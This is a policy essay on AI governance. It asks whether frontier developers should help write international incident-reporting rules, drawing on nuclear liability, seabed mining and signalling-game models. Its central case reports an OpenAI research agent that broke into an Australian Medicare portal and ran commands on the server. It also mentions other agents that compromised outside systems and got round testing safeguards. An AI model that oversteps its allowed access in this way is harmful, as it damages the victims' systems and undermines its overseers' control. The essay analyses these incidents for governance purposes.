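Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The reports did not describe any enforcement powers. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch. The White House Accord that developers signed on 29 September is a separate set of voluntary commitments.

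According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight and turned to this design only after a draft executive order that would have provided that oversight failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Two weeks before the report, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would build voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that these would complement mandatory federal rules and democratic oversight. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who had attended the Evian lunch, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel".

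The missing supervision changes what the organisation could do, whatever the companies intended. A broker expelled from FINRA for hiding misconduct generally loses the right to deal with the public, whereas a developer expelled from the Standards Authority for hiding an incident could keep releasing models. Expulsion would harm the developer only if customers, insurers or a government insisted on membership. And if the founding companies agreed on a narrow definition of "incident", no public agency would have the power to make them revise it.

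The Standards Authority would be an American industry body, but its standards could spread to other countries. Under OpenAI's September plan, national industry bodies would work with CAISI, and CAISI would work with institutes abroad. A definition that three companies agreed on in the autumn could reach a Japanese or Kenyan regulator a year later as a proposed international standard. Those governments could refuse to adopt it, but they would have less influence over a finished text than if they had helped write it.

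### What governments have asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the governments' call on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By the next day, 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, according to the text the Finnish president published.

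According to Stanciuc, the leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional bodies to coordinate common standards and make sure that countries in every region can use trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

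In that account, companies have duties but no part in the institution, though the leaders did not rule out giving them one. An institution that brings states together could still let developers observe, advise or help with drafts, as the International Telecommunication Union does. The call is not binding, but verifying compliance would give the institution a stronger role than anything in OpenAI's September paper, where each government decides whether a standard applies.

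Companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November alongside governments and researchers. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that the signatories pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Signing did not give the companies a say in the rules that governments adopt later.

The table compares the proposals. "Open" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

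| Proposal | Seat for developers | Binding force | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | None described; governments are the members | Open | A member |
| Companies at Evian, June | Open | Open | Excluded, in Amodei's reported remarks |
| Wheeler's reply, July | Take part with governments and civil society | Enforceable | Open |
| Altman's forum, July | Open; perhaps among the "others" | Access depends on following the rules | Open |
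| OpenAI's standards, September | Consulted; may draft through industry bodies | Voluntary unless a government adopts them | Not among the institutes listed |
| Anthropic, September | None described | An agency could block releases | Possible coordination, including a treaty |
| Google's FARO | Industry funds it | Certification under government supervision | Not applicable; a US body |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Companies found it and set the standards | Enforcement powers open | Not applicable; a US industry body |
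| Governments' call, September | None described | Mandatory testing; an institution to verify compliance | Did not sign |

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the governments' call. Britain may join later, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during its coming presidency of the G20. The absence of the United States and China is harder to make up for, because most of the leading developers are under the jurisdiction of one of those two governments.

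On the weekend before the call, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Officials would need to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. On the Monday, OpenAI published its proposal for common severity levels, which covers incidents in testing as well as in real use. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, expected industry recommendations to strongly influence the American approach to China. If US negotiators used those levels in the talks, OpenAI would have helped to define a reportable incident for both countries without a seat in any international body.

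## The argument from accountability

Under the proposals of 2026, developers could influence the rules on AI incidents a good deal while owing few duties under them. One argument for giving them a seat starts from that imbalance. If companies are going to shape the rules anyway, they should do it as members that have signed up to obligations. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers decide which AI systems to train, test and deploy.
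2. Whoever controls a risk should answer for it.
3. International rules bind states, and they reach companies only through national laws that differ from country to country.
4. A seat in the rule-making body, with obligations that the company signs, would close the gap that those laws leave.

The conclusion is that developers should be inside the body and bound by its rules. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 tests each premise, because the government did not hear of it for almost three months.

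### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on an internal research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI said the agent read parts of some program files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence that it accessed patient records.

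OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a huge number of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

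The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document what had happened, then knew for at least 29 more without telling Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the Australian government. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened only the 29 days, though a rule that also named the right recipient might have saved most of the nine. The first 54 days were a failure of monitoring, which a duty to report does not fix by itself.

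*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to wanting to give the government a full account and needing time to investigate. The company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI does not seem to have had any legal duty to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Australia's general data breach scheme covers only personal information and puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case was the victim. California's frontier AI law did not apply to OpenAI's hacks that summer. OpenAI had signed the EU's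 code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code's reporting deadlines did not cover events like another of its incidents, which involved a German wiki, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI had no outside rule to apply, so it used its own criterion for disclosure. It decided that the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet that criterion because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age reported that the agent had been seeking non-public data there. If both describe the same activity, OpenAI's criterion depended on what the agent obtained and ignored what it was trying to do. A government might well have chosen a different test.

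The company also chose when to tell the public. On 16 September it disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting such problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Australians learned of the Medicare breach from their prime minister a week later.

### Control and responsibility

This case supports the premise that developers control the risk. Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, but OpenAI decided to let an agent with reduced safeguards use the live internet. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company blocked live access in these research environments and gave its models stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. Since OpenAI could reduce the risk this much by changing its own settings, it had considerable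 control over it.

That control weakens after release. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, warned that new capabilities can go undetected during development and that people can easily copy a model once it is released. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them.

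The principle that whoever controls a risk should answer for it has a long history in law. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, English judges held that people who bring something dangerous onto their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they were not careless. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued on economic grounds that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Either approach would make OpenAI chiefly responsible for the breach. But Services Australia also had some control, because it ran a server that accepted commands from strangers, and the principle does not settle how to divide responsibility between them.

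It also doesn't settle what answering for a risk involves. Compensation would have achieved little here, because the breach did hardly any measurable damage. Albanese called its direct implications "minor". Australia mostly needed a prompt explanation and some power to act if the explanation was poor. It got an explanation in October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee that could question him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The consequences so far have been bad publicity, which is enough to meet Bovens's definition of accountability, and the prospect of stricter laws.

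OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it intended to "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such behaviour. That may lead to a better rule, but it does not hold the company accountable for the last breach.

### What one country can do

The Medicare case supports the premise about uneven national law. A Californian company's agent broke into an Australian server, and neither place legally required the company to report it. However, Australia's response shows that a country can fill much of the gap alone. On 10 November Albanese said the government would set up a regulator and require AI companies to report breaches, through legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly, according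 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Existing hacking laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent acts in a way nobody planned. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

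These plans are still some way from becoming law. Bot Mutiny points out that the review behind them asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting and changes to the criminal law. The review also suggested exploring legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Such protections would probably lead to more reports, but if a regulator could never use a report against the company that filed it, the company would face fewer consequences for what it disclosed.

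Australia can expect American companies to obey such a law because they want things from it. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for exemptions from copyright law to train models on Australian work. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee proposed making companies give security agencies early access to new models before training them in Australia. A small country with few customers has much less bargaining power, and a developer could ignore its law or leave its market. The gap is therefore widest for the countries with the least power over developers, and an international rule would help them most. Even Australia wants an international rule, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the review mentions work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident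 reporting".

### Nuclear operators: liable without a vote

The weakest premise is that a seat would close this gap, because it combines a role in making rules with a duty to follow them. The nuclear industry has long separated the two. Western European governments agreed the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention followed in 1963 for countries anywhere in the world. Only states can join, so the companies that run nuclear plants have no vote. The treaties nevertheless give those companies heavy and specific duties:

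1. The state where a plant stands designates or recognises its operator, usually a power company.
2. The operator is liable for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. Victims must show that a nuclear incident caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.
3. Liability is "channelled" to the operator. Victims claim against the operator alone, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.
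4. The operator must have insurance or other financial security to pay claims, up to a set amount.
5. The courts of one member state, normally the one where the accident happened, hear the claims, and other members enforce their judgments.

A family across the border can therefore obtain compensation from a company that never agreed to the treaty. National law imposes the duty on the operator, but every member accepts the same basic rules, so the results vary much less between countries than the third premise implies.

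The nuclear industry still had influence. A 1959 study by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, a US trade association, helped develop the idea of channelling. The idea suited American manufacturers, who wanted to export reactors without facing lawsuits abroad. Operators benefited from limits on their liability. Under the original Vienna Convention, a state could set the limit as low as $5 million per incident, measured by the dollar's value in gold in 1963. Later amendments raised the minimums considerably.

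The United States and China joined neither treaty. The United States had its own nuclear liability law from 1957 and later joined a separate treaty on compensation. Giving power companies a vote would not obviously have led either country to join, since governments made that decision.

An AI treaty could copy the idea of channelling by making the developer responsible for whatever its agents do during tests. Australia would not then have to work out whether a model, a piece of test software or a contractor was to blame before it could demand an explanation. The treaty would have to say where an AI incident happens, because the agent was running on OpenAI's systems while the server it broke into belonged to the Australian government. It would also need to go beyond compensation, which is all that the nuclear liability treaties deal with. (Prevention comes under other agreements, such as the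 Convention on Nuclear Safety.)

### Seabed miners: a contract without a vote

Deep-sea mining comes closer to the arrangement in the fourth premise, since companies take on obligations directly to an international body. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company that wants to explore there needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. The contract requires the company to obey the Authority's rules, but the company has no vote on them. The Authority can inspect the work, fine the company and, for serious breaches, suspend or end the contract.

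In 2010 the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, what a sponsoring state has to do. The question came from Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people. It had sponsored a mining company and feared that it could not afford to pay if the company caused serious damage. The Chamber gave its advisory opinion in February 2011:

- A sponsoring state must try to ensure that the company complies, using adequate means and its best efforts. This is a duty of due diligence and does not guarantee the result.
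- Due diligence requires the state to pass laws and enforce them. A contract between the state and the company is not enough.
- Rich and poor states generally have the same duties. Otherwise companies could register in states with lax rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience.
- The state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and the failure led to damage. If it did everything required and the company cannot pay, some damage may go uncompensated. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such cases.

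A mining company therefore has obligations under both its contract and its sponsor's law. If AI had similar rules, OpenAI would sign a contract that required it to report incidents, and the United States would have to pass and enforce a law requiring the same. If the US government did this poorly, OpenAI would still have to follow the contract.

This is a serious problem for the argument for a seat, because signing closes the accountability gap and a vote does nothing more to close it. If "inside" only ever meant signing, as a defender could reply, then the argument supports binding developers but gives no reason to let them vote.

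The comparison is also weak because companies sign the Authority's contracts to get access to minerals it controls, and no AI body controls anything similar. Governments could create an incentive by making a signature a condition of selling AI services, buying chips or winning public contracts. Even then, a company might look for a way to avoid signing. In April 2025 The Metals Company, which owns the firm that Nauru sponsored, applied instead for mining permits under the law of the United States, which has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention.

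### What signatures would have changed

The table compares two hypothetical bodies as of June 2026. The first has only states as members, and the United States is not one of them. The second has the same members and has also signed contracts with developers, but neither body gives developers a vote.

| Stage | States only | What signed contracts would add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the breach | Sets a monitoring standard for members to put into law | A promise from OpenAI to monitor its test runs |
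| Telling Australia | Sets a deadline and lists an official contact for each country | A duty to meet the deadline even if no national law requires it |
| Explaining the breach | Can ask questions; a member's regulator may be able to demand answers | A duty to hand over logs and answer questions |
| Judging the company's conduct | Can investigate and publish its findings | OpenAI's consent to the procedure |
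| Imposing consequences | Members can act against OpenAI in their own markets | Penalties set out in the contract |

The body of states could have solved the public inbox problem by keeping a list of official contacts, as governments already do for nuclear accidents under a treaty they agreed after Chernobyl. It could also have adopted a reporting deadline, but the deadline would have bound OpenAI only if Australia had put it into its own law.

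Contracts requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have made the most difference between 12 August and 10 September. OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, whether or not the US or Australia had passed a law. The accountability argument is strongest here, because a company's signed commitment matters most when its home government doesn't act.

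Getting every developer to sign would still be hard, as it was with the Paris Declaration, and so would enforcing the contract. The contract could send disputes to arbitration, and most countries, including the United States and China, have joined a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But those two countries apply the treaty only to commercial disputes, and a developer could argue that a penalty for late reporting is not commercial. The contract might therefore have to rely on member states for its most serious penalties, such as barring a company from their markets.

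The Australian committee also suggested placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert might have learned of the Medicare breach by 12 August and could have told the government without waiting for OpenAI to decide. Hausenloy and Dennis similarly wanted companies to submit their safety plans to international scrutiny. Both ideas give outsiders more access to companies, and neither requires companies to help write the rules.

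### Do companies obey rules they helped to write?

Supporters of a vote for developers can accept that a company may be bound by rules it did not write and still argue that companies comply better with rules they helped write. A company that took part understands the rule's purpose, is more likely to consider it fair, and will find it harder to complain later that the rule is unworkable.

Experimental evidence supports this. In a study published in 2019, Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig gave randomly chosen Vietnamese firms a chance to comment on a draft safety regulation. Those firms were later more willing to let inspectors in and complied better than firms not given the chance. The study is unusually good evidence because the firms did not select themselves. But the firms only commented on the draft, so the results support consulting companies and do not show that giving them a vote would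 improve compliance further.

The American chemical industry's trade association wrote its own safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that companies in the scheme were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. They argued that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to join, so the study cannot isolate the effect of writing the rules as well as an experiment could. It does suggest that having an industry write its own rules achieves little without penalties.

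AI developers also say they would accept rules written by others. The Thai news site RYT9 reported that Kwon told the October hearing a law would spare OpenAI from deciding alone whether to notify a government. Anthropic's representative also welcomed a reporting law. *Tech at the Table* (de Mooij, Camelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 32 private-sector organisations in which the most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes. The survey is small, and companies can easily support a law before anyone has drafted it. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its support for the Australian law conditional on a vote.

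### The compliance defence

Letting companies write the rules is also risky, because a company can later defend itself by pointing out that it followed them. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not as proof. They are wary of standards that an industry sets for itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

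Legislation can make the defence much stronger. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many claims for damages under state law. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given AI developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified them. If national laws gave the same status to an international standard, developers who vote on the standard would be voting on their own protection from lawsuits.

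Suppose the body had decided, with OpenAI's support, that companies must report a breach only if an agent obtains personal information. OpenAI says the Medicare breach involved no personal information, so the company could have complied with this rule without telling Australia. Its silence would then have been easier to defend than it was with no rule.

The body could avoid this by stating that compliance is never a defence in court, but companies would then have less reason to spend money on meeting the standard. As a compromise, it could allow the defence only for rules that public authorities had adopted without the companies' votes. Developers would then have to choose between a vote and legal protection, and they might choose the protection.

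### Judging one's own case

One objection to giving developers a vote rests on the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own case. In a famous early example, the College of Physicians in London fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and it was entitled to keep half of such fines. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke ruled against the College, objecting that it was both a judge and a party to the dispute.

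The principle clearly excludes developers from enforcing the rules. OpenAI could not sit on a panel that decides whether it reported the Medicare breach too late. Replacing OpenAI with Anthropic would not solve the problem. Anthropic revealed in July that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, so it might want to avoid a strict precedent. Other competitors might favour a penalty for OpenAI because it could help them.

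Interpreting the rules raises the same difficulty. If a rule requires companies to report "material access" to a protected system, somebody has to decide whether reading program files and settings is material. That decision would settle the Medicare case, though no one would call it a judgment.

The principle less clearly excludes developers from voting to adopt rules. Rules are general, and people often vote on rules that affect them. Members of parliament pay the taxes they vote for, and employers vote on labour treaties at the International Labour Organization. But those treaties apply to millions of employers, whereas a rule on frontier AI might apply to six companies, each with known incidents. A vote in October 2026 on whether breaches that involved no personal data should count would have come close to a vote on OpenAI's conduct in June. Governments also vote on treaties that bind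 them, but they can at least claim to represent a public that may remove them. So the principle gives a good reason to keep developers from voting on rules, but a weaker one than it gives for keeping them out of enforcement.

Under the argument from accountability, developers could still give evidence and help with drafting. Parties to a lawsuit testify, and their lawyers often propose wording for the court's order. OpenAI's engineers could explain what their logs show and why the company took until August to find the breach. They could also draft a scale for grading incidents, as long as the people who adopt it are free to change or reject it.

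The same standard should apply to governments. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the Australian review, with help from Services Australia, where OpenAI's email had gone unnoticed for a day and a half. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security. An international panel on the breach would have had to exclude Australian officials as well as OpenAI, at least when it examined why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

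## The argument from knowledge

A body that did not let developers judge incidents would still need their knowledge. Suppose it has agreed that companies must report any break-in by an AI agent and now has to choose a deadline. If the deadline is too short, companies will file reports that are wrong or nearly empty, but if it is too long, the victim will keep running a compromised server. The right deadline depends on how fast engineers can work out from the logs what an agent did, and developers employ the people with the most experience at this.

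Supporters of a seat argue that developers should help make the rules because uninformed rules will not work. Their argument depends on how much developers know that others don't, and on whether the body can get that knowledge without giving developers a say in its decisions.

### What developers know

A rule adopted this year will apply to next year's systems, and a developer may already be running an early version of one. Developers also know about incidents that outsiders never hear of, and nobody outside a company can say how many near misses it has for every break-in it reports. A developer can estimate the cost of monitoring every test run, but it has a reason to quote a high figure, and outsiders have little to check it against.

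OpenAI agrees that governments know too little. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) says policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI is speeding up its own development and whether safeguards are keeping pace. It proposes that public testers evaluate the most capable models before release and that certified outsiders periodically assess companies, including their internal use of AI.

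Governments have knowledge of their own, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, which OpenAI says no company can replicate. A body that grades the severity of incidents would need this knowledge too, since the danger of a leak depends partly on who is trying to exploit it.

Part of the developers' lead is also temporary. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent models with downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can test a downloaded model without permission. But the download does not include the first developer's incident records or its budget for safeguards, so the lead lasts longest on the facts that matter most for an incident rule.

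### Access on the companies' terms

Government testers see unreleased models mostly because developers let them. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Yet it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

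That goodwill proved unreliable in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the reason: "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

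Access returned after 17 days, when the US government dropped its request. Giving developers a seat in an international body would not have prevented the interruption, because the US government could still have made the same request of them. An international body therefore depends on both the developers and their home governments for its facts.

The US government has only a little more formal power over access than Britain does. A presidential order in June invited developers to give security agencies up to 30 days with a model before release, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the White House finalised the testing framework, which is voluntary and covers hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’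 hacking powers* (2026). The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so other countries could not copy it.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on a company that refuses, given that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. The government has also become firmer about security incidents, with President Trump's AI task force saying on 9 October that developers must report those involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

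What US officials learn may not reach an international body intact. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Foreign governments might reasonably wonder whether politics had affected a finding before it reached them.

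The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former US government AI advisers and a co-author, describes how testers generally get access to models. Each company decides for each release whether to grant access, and testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who sees an agent do something alarming could therefore be unable to tell the people drafting a rule on that behavior. People able to test frontier models well are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector. Britain's institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less, so governments can compete for them, but most countries have no such institute.

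The Council on Foreign Relations article also points out that there is no settled science of measuring these systems. This slightly weakens the argument from knowledge, because developers may not know the answers either. OpenAI, for example, was slow to find out what its agent had done in Australia.

### Advice from an interested expert

A body that needs a developer's knowledge can ask for advice or let the developer decide. Economists compare these options using the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which an expert knows the facts but wants a somewhat different decision from the person asking for advice.

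Suppose the right reporting deadline is somewhere between 0 and 100 hours, and the rule-making body considers every point in that range equally likely. The developer knows the right deadline but wants one 10 hours longer. The body's loss is the square of the difference between the deadline it sets and the right one, so an error of 20 hours is four times as bad as an error of 10. Economists usually rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the developer's bias, b, equal to 0.1.

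Without advice, the body should choose the midpoint, 50 hours. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.083. The square root of that is 0.29, so the body typically misses by about 29 hours.

Asking the developer is of limited help. Suppose the right deadline is 50 hours and the developer wants 10 more. If the body believes whatever it hears, the developer will say 60. If the body learns to subtract 10, the developer will say 70. The body therefore can't rely on an exact figure, but a vaguer statement can be credible. The developer can truthfully say whether the right deadline is below 30 hours or between 30 and 100, and the body then picks the middle of that range, which is 15 hours in the first case and 65 in the second.

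The dividing line has to be at 30 for this to work. A developer that knows the right answer is exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. If the right answer is 20, it would like 30 and so prefers 15 to 65. If the right answer is 50, it would like 60 and so prefers 65. The expected loss is 0.031, equivalent to a typical miss of about 18 hours. Dividing the scale into three ranges would not work, because the developer would then gain by exaggerating.

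If the body lets the developer set the deadline, the deadline will always be 10 hours too long, for a loss of 0.1 squared, or 0.010. That is less than a third of the loss with advice alone, because the developer uses everything it knows and its bias adds only 10 hours.

In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein showed that this holds quite generally when the expert's bias is small. In the deadline example, advice is worth something only up to a bias of 25 hours, and throughout that range the body does better to let the developer decide than to ask for advice. Between 25 and 29 hours, the body learns nothing by asking, but the developer's choice is still better than a blind guess. Above about 29 hours (b = 0.29), the body does better to ignore the developer and pick 50, because the developer's choice always misses by more than 29 hours, while the guess typically misses by 29.

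This supports giving developers a great deal of power only if the body can promise not to interfere with their decisions. A body that saw the developer choose 60 hours could work out that 50 was right and change the deadline. Expecting this, the developer would choose a higher number, and the body would be back to interpreting advice. Governments that keep the final say, as drug regulators do at the International Council for Harmonisation, are formally in the position of the rule-maker who only gets advice. A developer with one vote among many also has much less than full control, so the model exaggerates both the benefit and the harm a seat can bring.

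### Getting the facts without giving up the decision

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers a decision-maker who consults two experts who both know the truth. It shows that the second expert adds no information if they are biased in the same direction as the first, and at least as strongly. If every developer wants a longer deadline, six developers are no more informative than the one with the smallest bias, even though they have six votes.

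Experts with opposed interests are much more useful. Suppose an informed representative of the victims, who wants a shorter deadline, speaks first and says 50 hours. The developer can either agree or name a figure at least 20 hours higher, which the body will then adopt. If 50 is right, the developer wants 60. Since 70 is as far from 60 as 50 is, the developer gains nothing by objecting and may as well agree. If the victims' representative had said 45, the developer would have objected and got 65, which is closer to what it wants. The victims would then have ended up with a longer deadline than the truth would have got them.

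In this arrangement the body learns the exact answer whenever that answer is below 80 hours. Above 80, the developer's objection would exceed the top of the scale and no longer works as a threat, so the body settles on 90. The expected loss falls to about 0.0007. The journal version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. But if both sides are extreme, each wanting to move the deadline by 50 hours or more, the body learns nothing from either.

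It is hard to find an opponent who knows as much as the developer. People whose servers an agent has broken into do not have the developer's logs. A public tester with good access might know enough, or a former employee. Rival developers would be suitable opponents on questions where they disagree. Anthropic and Meta disagree about review before release, for example, so a body deciding on it could learn something from hearing both. They probably have similar views on reporting deadlines, because both would have to file the reports.

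Another option is to change what the developer can say. Crawford and Sobel assume that the expert can say anything and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which an expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. The listener can then learn something from the expert's silence. A developer whose investigations took 90 hours would show its records to justify a long deadline. The body would then suspect that any developer that stayed silent had needed less time, so a developer whose investigations took 80 hours would show its records too, and the same reasoning would apply to developers with progressively shorter investigations.

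This works only if the body knows that the evidence exists and the company can show it easily. A developer can stay silent about an incident that nobody suspects, and its logs may contain trade secrets. So a law would have to compel disclosure, punish false records and let an independent party compare those records with the raw logs. If the records establish the right deadline, the body can set it, and its loss is zero. It has no reason to accept a deadline 10 hours too long in return for knowledge it already has.

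The body could also let the developer decide within a limit. If the developer's bias is 10 hours, the best limit is 90 hours. The developer still adds 10 hours to most deadlines, but it can't add them at the top of the range. The table shows the typical miss in hours (the square root of the expected loss) under each arrangement for developers with different biases. The row for opposed experts assumes the developer speaks second.

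| Arrangement | Developer wants 5 hours more | 10 more | 20 more | 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without advice | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Ask the developer | 13 | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| Let the developer decide | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Let the developer decide, up to a limit | 5 | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| Hear two informed experts with opposed interests | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Compel disclosure that outsiders can check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

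Compelled disclosure removes most, but not all, of the case for a seat. Records of past investigations do not show whether a new monitoring tool will halve the time an investigation takes, and an engineer who has done the work can spot a clause that will not have its intended effect. Developers can contribute that judgement as drafters, and they already do so elsewhere. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI and in a consortium led by the US standards agency. It also says that testing by the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems, so outsiders with access can find problems the developer missed.

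The duty to disclose also has to cover the right events. OpenAI's June proposal would have required companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Later that month, an agent doing internal research broke into the Medicare portal, and a company could have argued that the duty did not cover the break-in because the model was not deployed. The September dispute over British testing suggests that the rule should also specify which countries receive the information.

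### Where the model breaks down

Krishna and Morgan assume that everyone knows how biased the experts are, but much of the disagreement over AI is about how biased the developers are. A developer may say that it wants the same deadline as the public because incidents damage its business, while its critics may say that it wants no deadline at all. OpenAI's conduct supports more than one estimate of its bias. It was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it later proposed a duty of prompt notice that would cover even incidents in testing.

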